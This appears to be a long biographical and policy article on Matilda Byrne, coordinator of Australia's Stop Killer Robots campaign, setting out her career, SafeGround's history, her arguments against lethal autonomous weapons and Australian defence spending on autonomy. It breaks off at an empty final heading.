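# Matilda Byrne: RMIT academic and national coordinator of Australia's Stop Killer Robots campaign

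## Education, university teaching and campaign posts

Matilda Byrne teaches at RMIT University in Melbourne and coordinates the Australian arm of Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition that wants a treaty on weapons that can choose and attack targets without human control. She does the campaign work from SafeGround, a small non-profit that began in the early 1990s as the Australian campaign against landmines. She is also co-president of the Australian Peace and Security Forum, a group that promotes public debate on national security.

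### Autonomous weapons and the campaign against them

An autonomous weapon uses sensor data to detect a target and apply force to it, without a human deciding on that particular attack. People give the weapon a description of what to look for and launch it. Its software then compares what the sensors pick up with that description, and the weapon attacks if it finds a match. The person who launched it may not know what it will hit, or when. Byrne's February 2026 article *Red Lines & AI Warfare* lists facial recognition, a heat imprint and an acoustic signature as possible sources of the sensor data. Diplomats at the United Nations call these weapons "lethal autonomous weapons systems", or LAWS.

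Many military machines have some autonomy but fall outside this definition. An aircraft or submarine can pilot itself while a human operator decides whether to fire. The definition depends on whether the machine selects a target and decides to attack it, which specialists call the critical functions. Byrne makes the same distinction. She lists self-piloting aircraft, submarines and tanks, but is most alarmed by algorithms that target and attack.

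Byrne's own definition of autonomous weapons broadened between 2020 and 2024. In a September 2020 podcast interview, transcribed in SafeGround's *Matilda Byrne on Australia's position on Killer Robots* (2025), she described weapons whose algorithms pick out people and decide to kill them without human oversight or intervention. That wording would exclude a weapon with a supervisor who can call off the strike. In *Taking Action to Stop Killer Robots* (December 2024), she defined autonomous weapons as those that use AI to select targets and choose if and when to attack, so that no human decides exactly when force will be used or on what. This definition can include supervised weapons and weapons that attack only vehicles.

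Her demand became more specific over the same years. In 2020 she wanted a ban on the weapons she had described. In 2024 she asked for new international law that would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and those that nobody can use with meaningful human control.

Meaningful human control is the campaign's standard for an acceptable weapon. It requires a person to understand the weapon and the situation well enough to decide on the use of force and be accountable for the result. An operator who presses a button without being able to tell what the machine has found does not meet this standard. The campaign uses "killer robot" to mean an autonomous weapon that works without such control. The standard is open to argument because "meaningful" does not specify how much the person must know, or how close to the moment of attack they must know it.

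The Stop Killer Robots coalition dates from 2012 and has its office in Geneva. *Stop Killer Robots*, an entry in Digital Watch's online guide to digital policy, puts the coalition's membership at more than 270 non-governmental organisations working in over 70 countries. The coalition urges all states to negotiate and adopt a treaty that guarantees meaningful human control over the use of force. SafeGround joined in January 2019 and leads the coalition's work in Australia.

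Volunteers run SafeGround through a national committee, which meets monthly by Skype or teleconference and gathers for two days each year to plan campaigns, according to the organisation. Much of its work is on what it calls legacy weapons, which are landmines, cluster munitions and other explosives that keep killing after a war ends, including Second World War ordnance in the Pacific islands. It also works on emerging weapons, mainly autonomous ones.

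Byrne is national coordinator of the Australian Stop Killer Robots campaign, and two of her colleagues have similar titles. Mette Eliseussen is national coordinator of SafeGround. She is a Norwegian-born campaigner who worked in Afghanistan for nearly seven years and has been active against landmines since 1992. Jeanne Wills coordinates a separate Stop Killer Robots campaign for the Pacific region.

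### From a master's degree to SafeGround

Byrne has a master's degree in international relations from the University of Melbourne. Her published biographies do not give the year, but she had the degree by September 2020, when a podcast host mentioned it while introducing her. SafeGround describes her particular interest as how arms control and disarmament can combine with strategic policy. Her research on small arms and light weapons, a class that includes rifles, machine guns and portable rocket launchers, led her to SafeGround.

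Byrne joined SafeGround's committee in 2015, during her studies, and has served it in communications and as secretary. She became campaign coordinator at the beginning of 2019, when SafeGround took over leadership of the Australian campaign. These details come from SafeGround's undated biography, *Matilda Byrne*, which dates her appointment to "when SafeGround launched and assumed leadership of the Australian efforts". SafeGround was by then about 27 years old and had used its present name since 2013, so "launched" should not be read as the organisation's founding.

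SafeGround began in 1992 as the Australian Network of the International Campaign to Ban Landmines. Its first coordinator was Patricia Pak Poy, a Catholic nun of the Sisters of Mercy. In 1995 the network presented the Australian government with a petition of 219,000 signatures for a total ban on anti-personnel mines, and it added another 25,000 by the end of the year. States concluded the Mine Ban Treaty in September 1997. The international campaign won the Nobel Peace Prize that year, and SafeGround counts itself a co-recipient in *Who We Are*. It was one member of a very large campaign, though Pak Poy, Eliseussen and the photographer John Rodsted all belonged to the prize-winning team.

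The network then took on cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area. Rodsted went to Lebanon right after the 2006 war and photographed the damage the bombs had done. According to SafeGround's *Our History*, those pictures and reports helped the Norwegian government advance the talks that led to the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions. At some point in these years the group was calling itself the Australian Network to Ban Landmines and Cluster Munitions. An independent directory at James Madison University in the United States also includes that name in the group's postal address.

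After two treaties were won, the members had to decide what the organisation should do next. Some of them had done field research on communities living among unexploded bombs in eastern Cambodia and turned it into a book, *In Search of Safe Ground*. The organisation's new name dates from that period. Rodsted wrote in SafeGround's *A Fresh Start for MiddleGround* (2021) that the name was more neutral and let the group branch out into other human security issues. The group went on to work on the treaty banning nuclear weapons, and then on autonomous weapons.

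In 2015 Byrne joined a body whose older members had twice helped to get a class of weapon outlawed, by collecting evidence of harm, rousing the public and lobbying governments. She drew on that history in her 2026 article, which named landmines and cluster munitions among the weapons on which countries had managed to agree treaties. The comparison is limited because her colleague Rodsted could photograph the victims of cluster bombs, whereas the campaign Byrne took over in 2019 was asking governments to act largely before the harm occurred.

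### Coordinator from 2019

In *SafeGround joins Campaign to Stop Killer Robots*, published on 28 January 2019, Byrne (2019) told supporters that her organisation had just become a member of the campaign and called for a treaty to prohibit the weapons before anyone developed or deployed them. Her author account on SafeGround's website also holds older posts, including a report on a peace network's conference in Melbourne and a round-up of feedback on SafeGround's 25th anniversary event. These posts fit the communications work that her biography describes.

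The University of New South Wales in Sydney put Byrne on a lunchtime panel on 17 April 2019 with Toby Walsh, a professor of AI, and the philosopher Jessica Whyte. The university billed her as a specialist in international security and disarmament (UNSW, 2019).

The dates of her term as SafeGround's secretary are less clear. Her speaker biography for a UNSW event in April 2019 describes her as both national coordinator of the campaign and secretary of SafeGround, but it may not reflect the posts she held then. Walsh's biography for the same event mentions his book *Machines Behaving Badly*, which came out in 2022, so somebody edited the speakers' details long after the event. SafeGround's list of committee members, which appears to date from about 2023, names the photographer and journalist Miriam Deprez as national secretary, so Byrne had given up that office by then but was still campaign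 coordinator.

### Doctoral research at RMIT

Byrne's doctorate was on humanitarian intervention rather than autonomous weapons, according to SafeGround, which places it in the field of international security and global governance. Humanitarian intervention is the use of force by outside states to stop mass killing or similar atrocities in another country, typically without its government's consent. In SafeGround's *Unpacking Australia's Arms Industry* (2025), another episode of the same podcast series, the host introduced her as completing a doctorate on the responsibility to protect. Under this closely related idea, which UN member states endorsed in 2005, every state must protect its people from genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity, and other states should be ready to act through the UN when one manifestly fails to. The two descriptions could easily refer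 to one thesis.

Her research on humanitarian intervention and her campaign both draw on international law and security studies. The research is about when states may use force at all, while the campaign is about the means they use once they are fighting and who decides to strike. Her biographies mention no training in computing, engineering or law, so her statements about what targeting software can do need support from sources other than her doctoral work.

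It is unclear whether she finished the doctorate. She was working on it in September 2020, and was still a doctoral student at RMIT's Social and Global Studies Centre in a biography of Byrne (2023) published that July by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, a society for the discussion of foreign policy. An undated author page at Declassified Australia, a news site that covers defence and foreign policy, describes her in nearly the same terms. The podcast episode on the arms industry is dated May 2025, and if it was recorded then, she was still a student at that time. But SafeGround published the transcript of her 2020 interview in the same month, so the episode may also be several years older than its date.

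The biography beneath her February 2026 article does not mention a completed or current doctorate. Web searches find no thesis under her name and no RMIT staff page, but this is weak evidence because universities sometimes delay publishing a thesis and casual teachers often have no staff profile. She may have completed the degree, suspended it or left it. It would be wrong to call her "Dr" without a source showing that she completed it.

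Byrne's writing on autonomous weapons is mostly advocacy and policy analysis. The closest to a university publication is *Autonomous Weapons Must Be Controlled Urgently* (2024), a policy brief she wrote for the University of Melbourne's Initiative for Peacebuilding before a UN summit.

### Teaching at RMIT

Byrne is a sessional academic at RMIT. Australian universities hire sessional academics as casual staff for a semester or part of one, usually at an hourly rate, to give lectures, lead tutorials and mark students' work. The contract normally includes no paid research time and no promise of another semester. Many doctoral students support themselves this way, and many people continue after they graduate, so the job does not show whether she completed her thesis.

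In 2023 she was a sessional lecturer in global governance, teaching disarmament, autonomous weapons and civil society's role in international decisions. Declassified Australia describes her as also teaching international relations and security. By February 2026 she was affiliated with the School of Global, Urban and Social Studies.

### The Australian Peace and Security Forum

The February 2026 article is the most recent dated source for her posts. At that time she was a sessional academic at RMIT, national coordinator of the Australian campaign and co-president of the Australian Peace and Security Forum.

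The Forum is much younger than SafeGround and has a wider remit. It started in 2024 as a non-partisan group at the University of Melbourne, according to *UN 2024 Summit of the Future* (2024), an event notice from AIIA ACT, the Canberra branch of the Australian Institute of International Affairs. Its founders wanted discussion of a comprehensive national strategy that the public could use to hold the government to account for Australians' peace and security. Their broad view of security covered dangers such as climate disruption, biodiversity loss, pandemics, nuclear proliferation, regional conflict, cyber threats and unregulated AI.

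The Forum works through reports and public talks. The peace activist Annette Brownlie circulated its first quarterly report, *Give Peace a Chance*, in April 2025 and described it as a collection by researchers on six issues (Brownlie 2025, *Australian Peace and Security Forum quarterly Review*). In July, Gareth Evans, a former Australian foreign minister, gave a talk for a Forum webinar on how Australia should respond to the confrontation between the United States and China. He published the talk as *Abandoning our Fears* (Evans 2025).

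Some of the people around the Forum come from the institutions that Byrne's campaign is trying to persuade. Its treasurer in 2024, Russell Rollason, had spent 14 years in the Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade. Its public officer, Michael Smith, is a retired major general. Smith and Albert Palazzo, a former director of war studies for the Australian Army, both spoke at a joint webinar with Rethinking Security, a British network with similar aims. The Forum puts Byrne in regular company with people from defence and diplomacy, though they may not share her view of autonomous weapons.

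The date she became co-president is not known. She was already close to the group in its first year. Her August 2024 policy brief, written for the university initiative that Rollason advised, dealt with the UN summit for which the Forum was then helping to prepare Australian proposals.

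## Her case against weapons that decide whom to kill

Byrne made her fullest case against autonomous weapons in a September 2020 podcast interview with her SafeGround colleague John Rodsted. Her articles from 2023, 2024 and 2026 make the same arguments, using newer weapons and wars as examples. Some of her claims are moral, some concern what the law requires, and some are predictions about how states will behave, so different kinds of evidence are relevant to them.

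### Decisions over life

Byrne finds the moral argument most compelling. She said on SafeGround's podcast that a human has to control decisions about another human's life or death, and that an algorithm alone should not make them. Her later articles add the idea of digital dehumanisation, which she defined in *Killing by Algorithm* (Declassified Australia, 2023) as reducing humans to data and then using the data in automated decisions that may harm them. She considers the most acute case to be a weapon that decides to kill someone on this basis.

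One objection is that people in war already kill others whom they know only as data. Artillery crews fire at map coordinates, and submarine crews fire at sounds. Byrne's answer, based on her definition, is that an artillery crew chooses the exact place and moment of the attack, while the user of an autonomous weapon does not.

Another objection is that these weapons might save lives. *I, Killer Robot* (The Strategist, 2024) notes that some people go as far as calling their use a "moral obligation". The usual reasoning is that a machine might make fewer mistakes than a frightened or exhausted soldier, in which case more civilians would die if armies refused to use it. Byrne's moral argument would hold even if that were true, because it does not depend on how often the machine is wrong, so no trial of a weapon could prove or disprove it. Whether people accept her argument depends on whether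 they think everyone is owed a human decision or care only about the number of deaths.

In 2026 Byrne wrote that autonomous weapons used against humans could worsen racial, gender and other discrimination. This warning is easier to test because trials could measure whether a system misidentifies some groups more often than others, but she gave no such measurements.

### Distinction and proportionality

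The rule of distinction in international humanitarian law requires fighters to tell combatants from civilians and to attack only lawful targets. Byrne gives the example of a child playing in the street who picks up a gun for two seconds and wonders what it is. A soldier may understand what is happening, but a machine looking for people with guns could find a match and fire. She concluded that a machine "just simply could not" make such judgements, and in 2023 she called them "inherently human evaluations".

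The example is convincing for a weapon that targets people in a town, but it has little bearing on one that shoots down missiles at sea. The Australian Defence Force already has a close-in weapon system, a ship's gun that automatically engages threats matching a set profile while a human supervises. Regan Ho describes it in *The Future is Limited*, a 2021 essay on The Forge, a Department of Defence website. Rodsted had also asked Byrne whether autonomous weapons could navigate a battlefield "perfectly", which soldiers cannot do either.

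Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Byrne argued that a machine could not make this judgement because it requires knowledge of the whole conflict and of values that nobody can quantify. But the law places the duty to make it on the people who plan and order an attack. If a commander has already judged that attacking any tank in a certain valley in the next half hour would be proportionate, the software only has to find tanks. The commander's judgement holds only while the facts stay the same, and a column of refugees may enter the valley after the launch. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) treats context-specific human assessments as a legal requirement.

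Byrne also criticised a Defence proposal to teach machines never to fire on a red cross symbol. She said a terrorist group could put the symbol on its van and become immune from attack. That is true, but the same trick can fool a soldier, and the mistake would spare a target rather than kill a civilian. Her wider point is harder to answer: no list of rules will cover every case, and a rule about symbols would not protect the child with the gun, who wears none.

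She was too certain that these weapons would be imprecise. Armed forces give precision as a reason for wanting them, but she said in 2020 that "we know that they will not be successful" in targeting military objectives correctly. She cited no trials, and accuracy depends on the weapon, the target and the surroundings, so software that reliably finds tanks in a desert may fail in a city.

### Responsibility for a mistake

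Byrne argues that nobody is responsible for the errors of a weapon that uses AI to choose its targets. Nobody can hold a robot to account. Under international law, she said, a person is responsible for a violation that he or she could foresee and did nothing to stop. But the person who deploys an AI weapon can "never understand" how it chooses its targets, she argued, and so cannot foresee its errors.

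Ho reached a similar conclusion after considering everyone who might be blamed. The programmer cannot predict what an advanced system will do. Unless they were negligent or deliberately misprogrammed it, they are in much the same position as the maker of a gun that someone else uses unlawfully. The machine does not understand right and wrong, and punishing it would achieve nothing. The commander can be held accountable for knowingly misusing the weapon, but Ho thought there would still be some deaths for which nobody was accountable. Ho recommended using such weapons only where a human can always exercise meaningful control.

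The words "never understand" go too far. Many AI systems store what they learn from examples in millions of numbers, so even their developers often cannot explain why the software took one object for a tank. But other weapons follow simple rules, such as flying towards a particular radar signal. Testers can also measure how often a system is wrong without knowing why. If tests show that a weapon mistakes one tractor in twenty for an armoured vehicle, a commander who launches it over farmland at harvest time can foresee that it may kill farmers. Byrne's concern is well founded once the enemy changes its camouflage or the developer updates the software, because earlier tests are then a poorer guide.

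Her account of the law also needs correcting. It resembles command responsibility, under which commanders answer for subordinates' crimes that they knew or should have known about and failed to prevent or punish. But an autonomous weapon is a weapon, not a subordinate, so a commander who launches one answers directly for that decision. The Department of Defence similarly replied that the chain of command retains accountability. In *Australia is Lagging in its Approach to Autonomous Weapons* (Australian Institute of International Affairs, 2023), Byrne reported this reply and objected that it did not address the core of the issue.

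She has a point, because naming the accountable officer does not prove that the officer is guilty. War crimes generally require intent or something close to it, and an officer surprised by what the weapon did may have had neither. The same problem exists without autonomy, for instance when a pilot mistakes a wedding party for a convoy. A state can also be responsible for what its forces do when no individual is guilty, and SIPRI (2021), a peace research institute in Stockholm, considers state responsibility alongside individual criminal responsibility. Byrne's statement that victims would have "no form of recourse" is therefore broader than the actual gap, which is mainly in the criminal punishment of individuals.

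### Faster wars, easier wars and misuse

Besides precision, Byrne listed speed and endurance among the military attractions of autonomous weapons. She accepted that machines react faster than people and do not tire, but thought their speed was dangerous because machines responding to each other would escalate the pace of war. Rodsted supported her with the story of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a computer warning of American nuclear missiles to be false. Rodsted told the story loosely, since Petrov's job was to assess and report the warning, and others would have decided whether to launch. It still shows how a person who doubts a machine can stop its error from spreading. However, a ship's crew may have only seconds to respond to a missile attack, and a defence that waited for human approval could lose the ship.

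Armed forces also want autonomy for a reason Byrne did not mention in 2020. A remote-controlled drone needs a radio link to its operator, and the enemy can jam that link or trace it to attack the operator. Foreign Affairs (2024) explained that autonomous drones are valuable in Ukraine because they do not rely on such links. This is a strong argument for a country under invasion, and Byrne does not answer it in her Declassified Australia articles.

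She also expects autonomous weapons to make war easier to start. A government that can send machines in place of troops does not have to tell voters that their relatives may die, and she thinks rich countries would be more willing to intervene abroad. Cruise missiles and remote-controlled drones already reduce the risk to soldiers, so her argument applies to remote warfare in general. Autonomy could make the problem worse by letting a few operators launch very large numbers of weapons. Fewer deaths among a country's own soldiers are also a benefit, and her argument holds only if the harm from extra wars is greater, which nobody can yet measure.

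Her remaining security argument is that governments, hackers and terrorist groups might also use the weapons. Soldiers may refuse an order to fire on a hundred thousand protesters in a square, she said, but a robot has no conscience and would follow its settings. A government could set it to attack everyone within a kilometre, or use it in domestic policing. Hackers might take it over. Terrorist groups could build crude versions cheaply, and she cited AI professor Toby Walsh's estimate that someone could build one in about four weeks.

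That estimate also complicates her remedy. If the weapons are so easy to make, a treaty among states may not keep them from terrorists, and a government prepared to massacre its citizens may not obey it. Byrne replied that such systems would be much harder to devise if nobody had developed them first. Rodsted added that a ban would remove the factories that could mass-produce them. A treaty could plausibly limit the scale of misuse this way, but it would do less to prevent the use of a single crude weapon.

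### Legal review and existing law

States that oppose new law say they already have rules and procedures for these weapons. Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, requires its members to review whether each new weapon would be lawful. Autonomous weapons make such reviews harder because their behaviour depends on where people use them. *Advancing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Wolf, Sanders, Liivoja and colleagues, 2024) reports on an expert meeting that the Australian Defence Force convened in Sydney in April 2024 to work on this problem, with participants from eight states. It was the second such meeting in just over a year. The Australian military takes these reviews seriously, though the methods were still under discussion.

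Australia, like its main allies, thinks existing law is enough. Australia, Canada, Japan, the Republic of Korea, the United Kingdom, and the United States (2023) proposed *Draft articles on autonomous weapon systems*, with prohibitions and other measures based on existing humanitarian law. According to The Strategist, the group accepts lethal autonomous weapons as long as they are not designed for use against civilians or without meaningful human intervention.

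In her 2026 article Byrne answered that countries interpret the existing law differently. She argued that clear prohibitions would help even Australia, Britain and the United States, because they develop military technology together and would then have common requirements. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) also called for a binding instrument that would prohibit unacceptable autonomous weapons and regulate all others. It warned that the way states now develop and use autonomous weapons could become difficult to reverse.

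The two sides are furthest apart over weapons that target people. Existing law allows soldiers to kill enemy combatants, and no rule expressly forbids using a sensor to select them. Even a careful legal review could therefore approve a weapon that Byrne finds morally unacceptable. If her moral argument is right, existing law is not enough; otherwise, the case for a treaty rests on the value of clearer and more uniform rules.

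### Gaza and Ukraine

Byrne's recent articles use two wars to show that the danger is close. In Gaza the Israeli military has used AI to propose targets. Its Lavender system rates people as suspected militants, while its Gospel system mainly proposes buildings. In *Australia Pushes Ahead in the AI Arms Race* (Declassified Australia, 2024), Byrne described these two and a tracking system called Where's Daddy? as systems that "suggest, select or monitor human targets". Two years later she called Lavender and the Gospel "AI target generation systems" and said that they produced lists of individuals, a description that does not fit the Gospel well.

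Systems such as Lavender, which propose targets, are not autonomous weapons by Byrne's own definition, because people decide whether to attack and then use other weapons to do it. But they may show how little human judgment a decision to attack can involve. The journalist Yuval Abraham, drawing on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, reported in April 2024 that officers had relied heavily on Lavender's lists and checked them quickly, reportedly approving its recommendations after about twenty seconds. The Israeli military acknowledged that Lavender existed but called it a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said the published figures were baseless.

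A 2026 article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional forum, describes this dispute and argues that it matters little whether the officers had 20 seconds or 200. Any army that receives AI recommendations in large numbers needs a clear procedure for humans to judge them and protection against automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. This supports Byrne's view that human control must be "meaningful", but it does not show that machines in Gaza chose and attacked people by themselves. Byrne also cites the number of Palestinians killed beside her account of these systems, but that figure does not show how many died because of an AI recommendation. A treaty limited to weapons that detect and attack targets would also not cover Lavender.

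The war in Ukraine is closer to what she fears. Both sides use loitering munitions, which are drones that circle over an area looking for a target, then crash into it and explode. In 2022 Australia sent Ukraine 300 Drone 40s, a type made by the Australian company DefendTex. Byrne's best example is the Ukrainian Saker Scout, a drone that a company spokesperson said could identify and attack 64 types of Russian "military objects" by itself. Byrne said that using it this way would bring autonomous weapons into combat, but she did not claim that Ukraine had done so.

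Observers disagreed in 2024 about whether autonomous weapons were already in use. The Strategist wrote in February that many militaries were using them. Human Rights Watch (2024), which helped found the campaign, said in June that human operators still made and supervised targeting decisions for loitering munitions. By 2026 Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* was describing daily casualties from autonomous weapons in Ukraine. Byrne's 2020 hope of banning the weapons before they had any victims can probably no longer be met.

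### From a ban to prohibitions and obligations

In 2020 Byrne called for a "ban", but by July 2023 she wanted "new specific prohibitions and legal obligations" instead. A few weeks later she suggested limiting how long and over how large an area a weapon with autonomous functions could operate. In her August 2024 policy brief, she called for a binding instrument to "address and control" autonomous weapons. She has continued to speak of prohibitions and obligations ever since.

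She still wanted to outlaw the weapons she had described in 2020. But her later definition was broader, and a total ban on everything in it would have covered systems she was prepared to accept under rules. Accepting those systems also makes her position less vulnerable to the objection in The Strategist that an outright ban is increasingly unrealistic.

SafeGround's *Australia and Autonomous Weapons* (2025), a primer that reproduces the international campaign's proposals, gives three elements for a treaty:

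- **A general obligation** to keep meaningful human control over the use of force.
- **Prohibitions** on autonomous weapons that target people, and on those that nobody can use with meaningful human control. The latter include weapons whose area and time of operation nobody can limit, and weapons whose triggers people cannot predict or understand.
- **Positive obligations** for all other autonomous weapons, covering how people make decisions, how the technology works and how forces operate it.

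A loitering munition that attacks armoured vehicles shows how these elements would work. Suppose its operator checks that civilians are unlikely to be present, then launches it over 25 square kilometres of open country for 30 minutes. The weapon does not target people, though a vehicle's crew may die. Its area and time are limited, and the operator knows from tests what will trigger an attack. The treaty would therefore allow it, subject to the positive obligations, which might require operator training, a fixed list of vehicle types and a way to call off the attack. If the operator could not predict whether it would also attack buses, the treaty would prohibit it.

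If the same munition's software were changed to look for people carrying rifles, the treaty would prohibit it, even if it never made a mistake and everyone in the trench below was an enemy soldier. This is where the proposal goes furthest beyond existing law. A critic could point out that the army might lawfully shell the same trench and do more damage to everything around it. Byrne would have to reply on moral grounds that a machine should not sort people and kill them. The line between targeting people and targeting objects is also not perfectly clear, since the primer does not settle whether a weapon that attacks motorcycles is targeting a vehicle or its rider.

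In the last version the weapon again attacks only vehicles, but nobody can restrict where it searches or when it stops. The operator may know what is on the road today but cannot know who will be driving there next week, so the treaty would prohibit this weapon too. Few small drones would fit that description, because their batteries or fuel soon run out, so the rule matters more for machines that can wait for weeks, such as armed underwater vehicles. Range can be a problem even on a short flight. The OWL, an Australian loitering munition that Byrne described in 2024, can travel 200 kilometres and loiter for 30 minutes. If its operator set no boundary, it could attack anywhere in a circle of about 125,000 square kilometres, nearly twice the area of Tasmania. If the OWL lets its operator set a boundary and the operator fails to do so, the weapon would remain legal under this prohibition, but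 the operator would have broken the obligation to keep meaningful human control.

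## Campaigning in Australia: universities, arms companies, Defence and parliament

Byrne's campaign publishes research on who is building autonomous military technology in Australia, publicises the findings and asks members of parliament to question the government about them. A small volunteer group cannot make Defence explain itself, but a senator or an MP can at least get an answer on the record.

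The campaign's public work began with small events. SafeGround's *Fully autonomous weapons*, an early campaign page, lists a photo stunt in central Melbourne in March 2019, an action at Parliament House in February 2020, and panels and webinars. SafeGround also used the page to ask readers to sign a petition and write to their MP. A later session for religious groups drew 50 people, according to SafeGround's *To Our Supporters and Those Who Have Just Found Us* (2022). Byrne's podcast interviews are part of SafeGround's series *Stay in Command*.

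### The 2020 report

Sarah Caldwell's *Australia Out of the Loop* (2020) is the campaign's main piece of research. Byrne edited it, and the international campaign helped pay for it. Its stated purpose was to persuade parliamentarians, defence personnel and AI experts to support a ban.

Caldwell found that Defence was spending heavily on autonomy and had not ruled out fully autonomous weapons. She recommended that the government support an international ban on these weapons and promise never to develop or use them. Until a treaty existed, she wanted universities and companies to adopt their own rules against contributing to such weapons.

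The report's evidence on money and partnerships is stronger than its evidence on the weapons themselves. The projects Caldwell described do not establish her conclusion that Defence was in some cases working explicitly on fully autonomous weapons. One was software to advise drone operators on the legal and ethical aspects of fire support, which she considered a positive use of AI. Another was Boeing's Loyal Wingman, an uncrewed aircraft now called Ghost Bat. An essay on The Forge described it only as having the potential to become Australia's first fully autonomous lethal weapon.

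### Universities

Most Australian universities do research with Defence, usually in engineering or computing, and Caldwell found no university policy that prevented this research from contributing to fully autonomous weapons. She called RMIT "particularly problematic" because of its long involvement in military research. RMIT was a founding member of Trusted Autonomous Systems, a research centre that brings together Defence, arms companies and universities. Byrne edited Caldwell's criticism while studying for her doctorate at RMIT.

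SafeGround returned to the subject in April 2025 with *Degrees of Defence* (Stanley, 2025). The article mentions neither Byrne nor a funder, so it counts as her organisation's work rather than hers. Stanley reported that every public university takes part in Defence's main research partnership programme. Another programme, Defence Trailblazer, was to receive A$50 million from the government, A$50 million from universities and an expected A$140 million from industry. No public database lists all the funding, so outsiders cannot calculate the total.

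The University of Melbourne acknowledged receiving A$3.5 million from the American arms company Lockheed Martin for doctoral scholarships and research in AI, machine learning and quantum sensing, but denied having a A$13 million partnership with the company. Stanley also listed dozens of degrees as relevant to autonomous systems, including general degrees in information technology. These degrees can teach relevant skills, but most of their students will never work on a weapon.

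The campaign wants each university to have a clear policy against helping to develop fully autonomous weapons, but does not ask them to give up defence research. Such a policy would be hard to apply because much of the research also has civilian uses. The Queensland University of Technology, for example, has developed a way for vehicles to navigate by camera when GPS fails, which could guide a rescue drone or a loitering munition. Caldwell reported that most of the universities she singled out had contracts giving Defence exclusive rights to the resulting technology. A university with such a contract could refuse a weapons project, but it would have little say over what Defence later did with its navigation software.

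Caldwell found no relevant policy at RMIT in 2020, but Stanley reported in 2025 that the university prohibited research on weapons that breach legal or international obligations. Either RMIT adopted the rule in the meantime or Caldwell missed it. A rule worded this way would not give Byrne what she wants, because the Australian government does not regard autonomous weapons as unlawful in themselves.

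Stanley proposed that universities set up ethics panels with outside members, assess possible humanitarian harm before approving a project, and publish basic research openly while restricting access to sensitive applications.

### Arms companies

Byrne pays particular attention to small Australian companies that make increasingly autonomous weapons. Caldwell reported that DefendTex's Drone 40 loitering munition is mainly under human control, but that several of the drones can use sensor data from one of them to start flying as an autonomous swarm. Byrne warned in Declassified Australia that operators would struggle to control a swarm with no limits on where or how long it flies.

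Cyborg Dynamics has worked with another Australian company, BIA5, on the Warfighter, an uncrewed armed ground vehicle. Skyborne Technologies makes the Cerberus GLH, a grenade-firing drone that a soldier can carry in a backpack. Cyborg Dynamics and Skyborne also set up Athena AI, whose software identifies, tracks and selects targets. Byrne reported in *Red Lines & AI Warfare* that an American company, now trading as Sightline Intelligence, bought Athena in 2025, and that Athena's software was being advertised as part of the Warfighter.

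Athena's software is the most important of these products for her argument, because good targeting software could turn a remote-controlled vehicle into an autonomous weapon with little change to the vehicle. But the same software can also mark a possible target on a screen and leave the decision to the operator. Byrne called it a dangerous step towards fully autonomous weapons, which is a fair description of the risk. Her articles do not show that the Warfighter or the Cerberus attacks anything without a human decision.

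Anduril is a much larger American company that expanded into Australia in 2022. It builds Ghost Shark, a very large uncrewed submarine, for the Royal Australian Navy. Ghost Shark pilots itself, but that alone does not make it an autonomous weapon. Byrne has also accused Anduril of complicity in war crimes in Sudan because of its partnership with an arms group from the United Arab Emirates. She did not name any weapon from that partnership that had reached Sudan, so the accusation needs much better support.

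The campaign wants companies to rule out fully autonomous weapons in their policies, or to write contracts that forbid Defence from using their technology in such weapons. Caldwell's model was Google, which adopted a policy against building AI for weapons after its employees protested against a Pentagon contract in 2018. Google dropped that commitment in February 2025. A company can abandon a voluntary policy at any time, which is one reason Byrne also wants binding law.

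### Public spending

Four sums in the 2020 report recur in discussions of the Australian programmes. They do not all rest on official documents:

| Programme | Amount | Source that Caldwell gave |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted Autonomous Systems | A$50 million over seven years | None specifically for the amount |
| Boeing's Loyal Wingman aircraft | A$40 million | IEEE Spectrum, an engineering magazine |
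| Autonomous land vehicles | Up to A$11.1 billion | Defence's 2020 force structure plan |
| Research on the ethics and law of autonomous systems | A$9 million | UNSW Canberra, a partner in the project |

The A$11.1 billion is the upper limit of planned spending, not money already spent. It covers autonomous vehicles in general, many of which may carry supplies or sensors rather than weapons.

The older figures are small compared with more recent ones. The government announced about A$1.7 billion for a fleet of Ghost Sharks in September 2025, and about A$1.4 billion for Ghost Bat that December. The Strategist's *The ADF is integrating AI faster than it can govern it* (2026) puts planned spending on uncrewed systems at A$12 billion to A$15 billion by the mid-2030s. Ghost Shark comes under a separate allocation of A$94 billion to A$130 billion for undersea warfare, most of which is unrelated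 to autonomy.

### AUKUS and Defence's reasons

AUKUS is a security partnership between Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Besides nuclear-powered submarines, it covers shared work on advanced technology, including AI, under Pillar II. Byrne argues that AUKUS makes Australia more dependent on the United States and draws it into developing autonomous weapons without agreed limits. Her examples include a 2024 naval exercise in which the partners tested Ghost Shark and the OWL-B loitering munition, and Boeing's new aircraft factory in Queensland, the company's first outside the United States. She also questions whether Australia or the United States benefits from the partnership.

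AUKUS can explain some of the recent investment, but Australia opposed a ban before the partnership began in 2021. The government called a ban premature in 2017 and told the UN in 2019 that existing law was enough. Byrne also points out that Australia signed the Mine Ban Treaty in 1997 although the United States did not, so the alliance does not determine Australia's position on every arms control question. Taking a separate position may be harder now because the three AUKUS countries are developing the technology together.

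Defence told a parliamentary committee that it wanted AI and autonomy for logistics, intelligence, surveillance, targeting, tracking and strikes. It also said that autonomous weapons could reduce casualties and the risk to its own personnel. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a defence think tank, said that automation would help Defence make better use of its limited number of trained people. Parliament of Australia's *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons related issues* records this evidence.

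These are good reasons for many kinds of autonomy, but they do not require Defence to keep the option of a weapon that selects human targets by itself. The same institute wanted to automate as many tasks as possible but advised keeping humans "in" or "on" the loop for lethal capabilities. A human in the loop approves each attack, while a human on the loop supervises and can intervene. Supervision might fall short of Byrne's standard if the supervisor had only seconds to react.

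SafeGround also cites a survey in which Australian cadets became less willing to deploy alongside autonomous systems as human control decreased. This suggests that some future officers share part of the campaign's concern.

### What Defence's rules required before 2026

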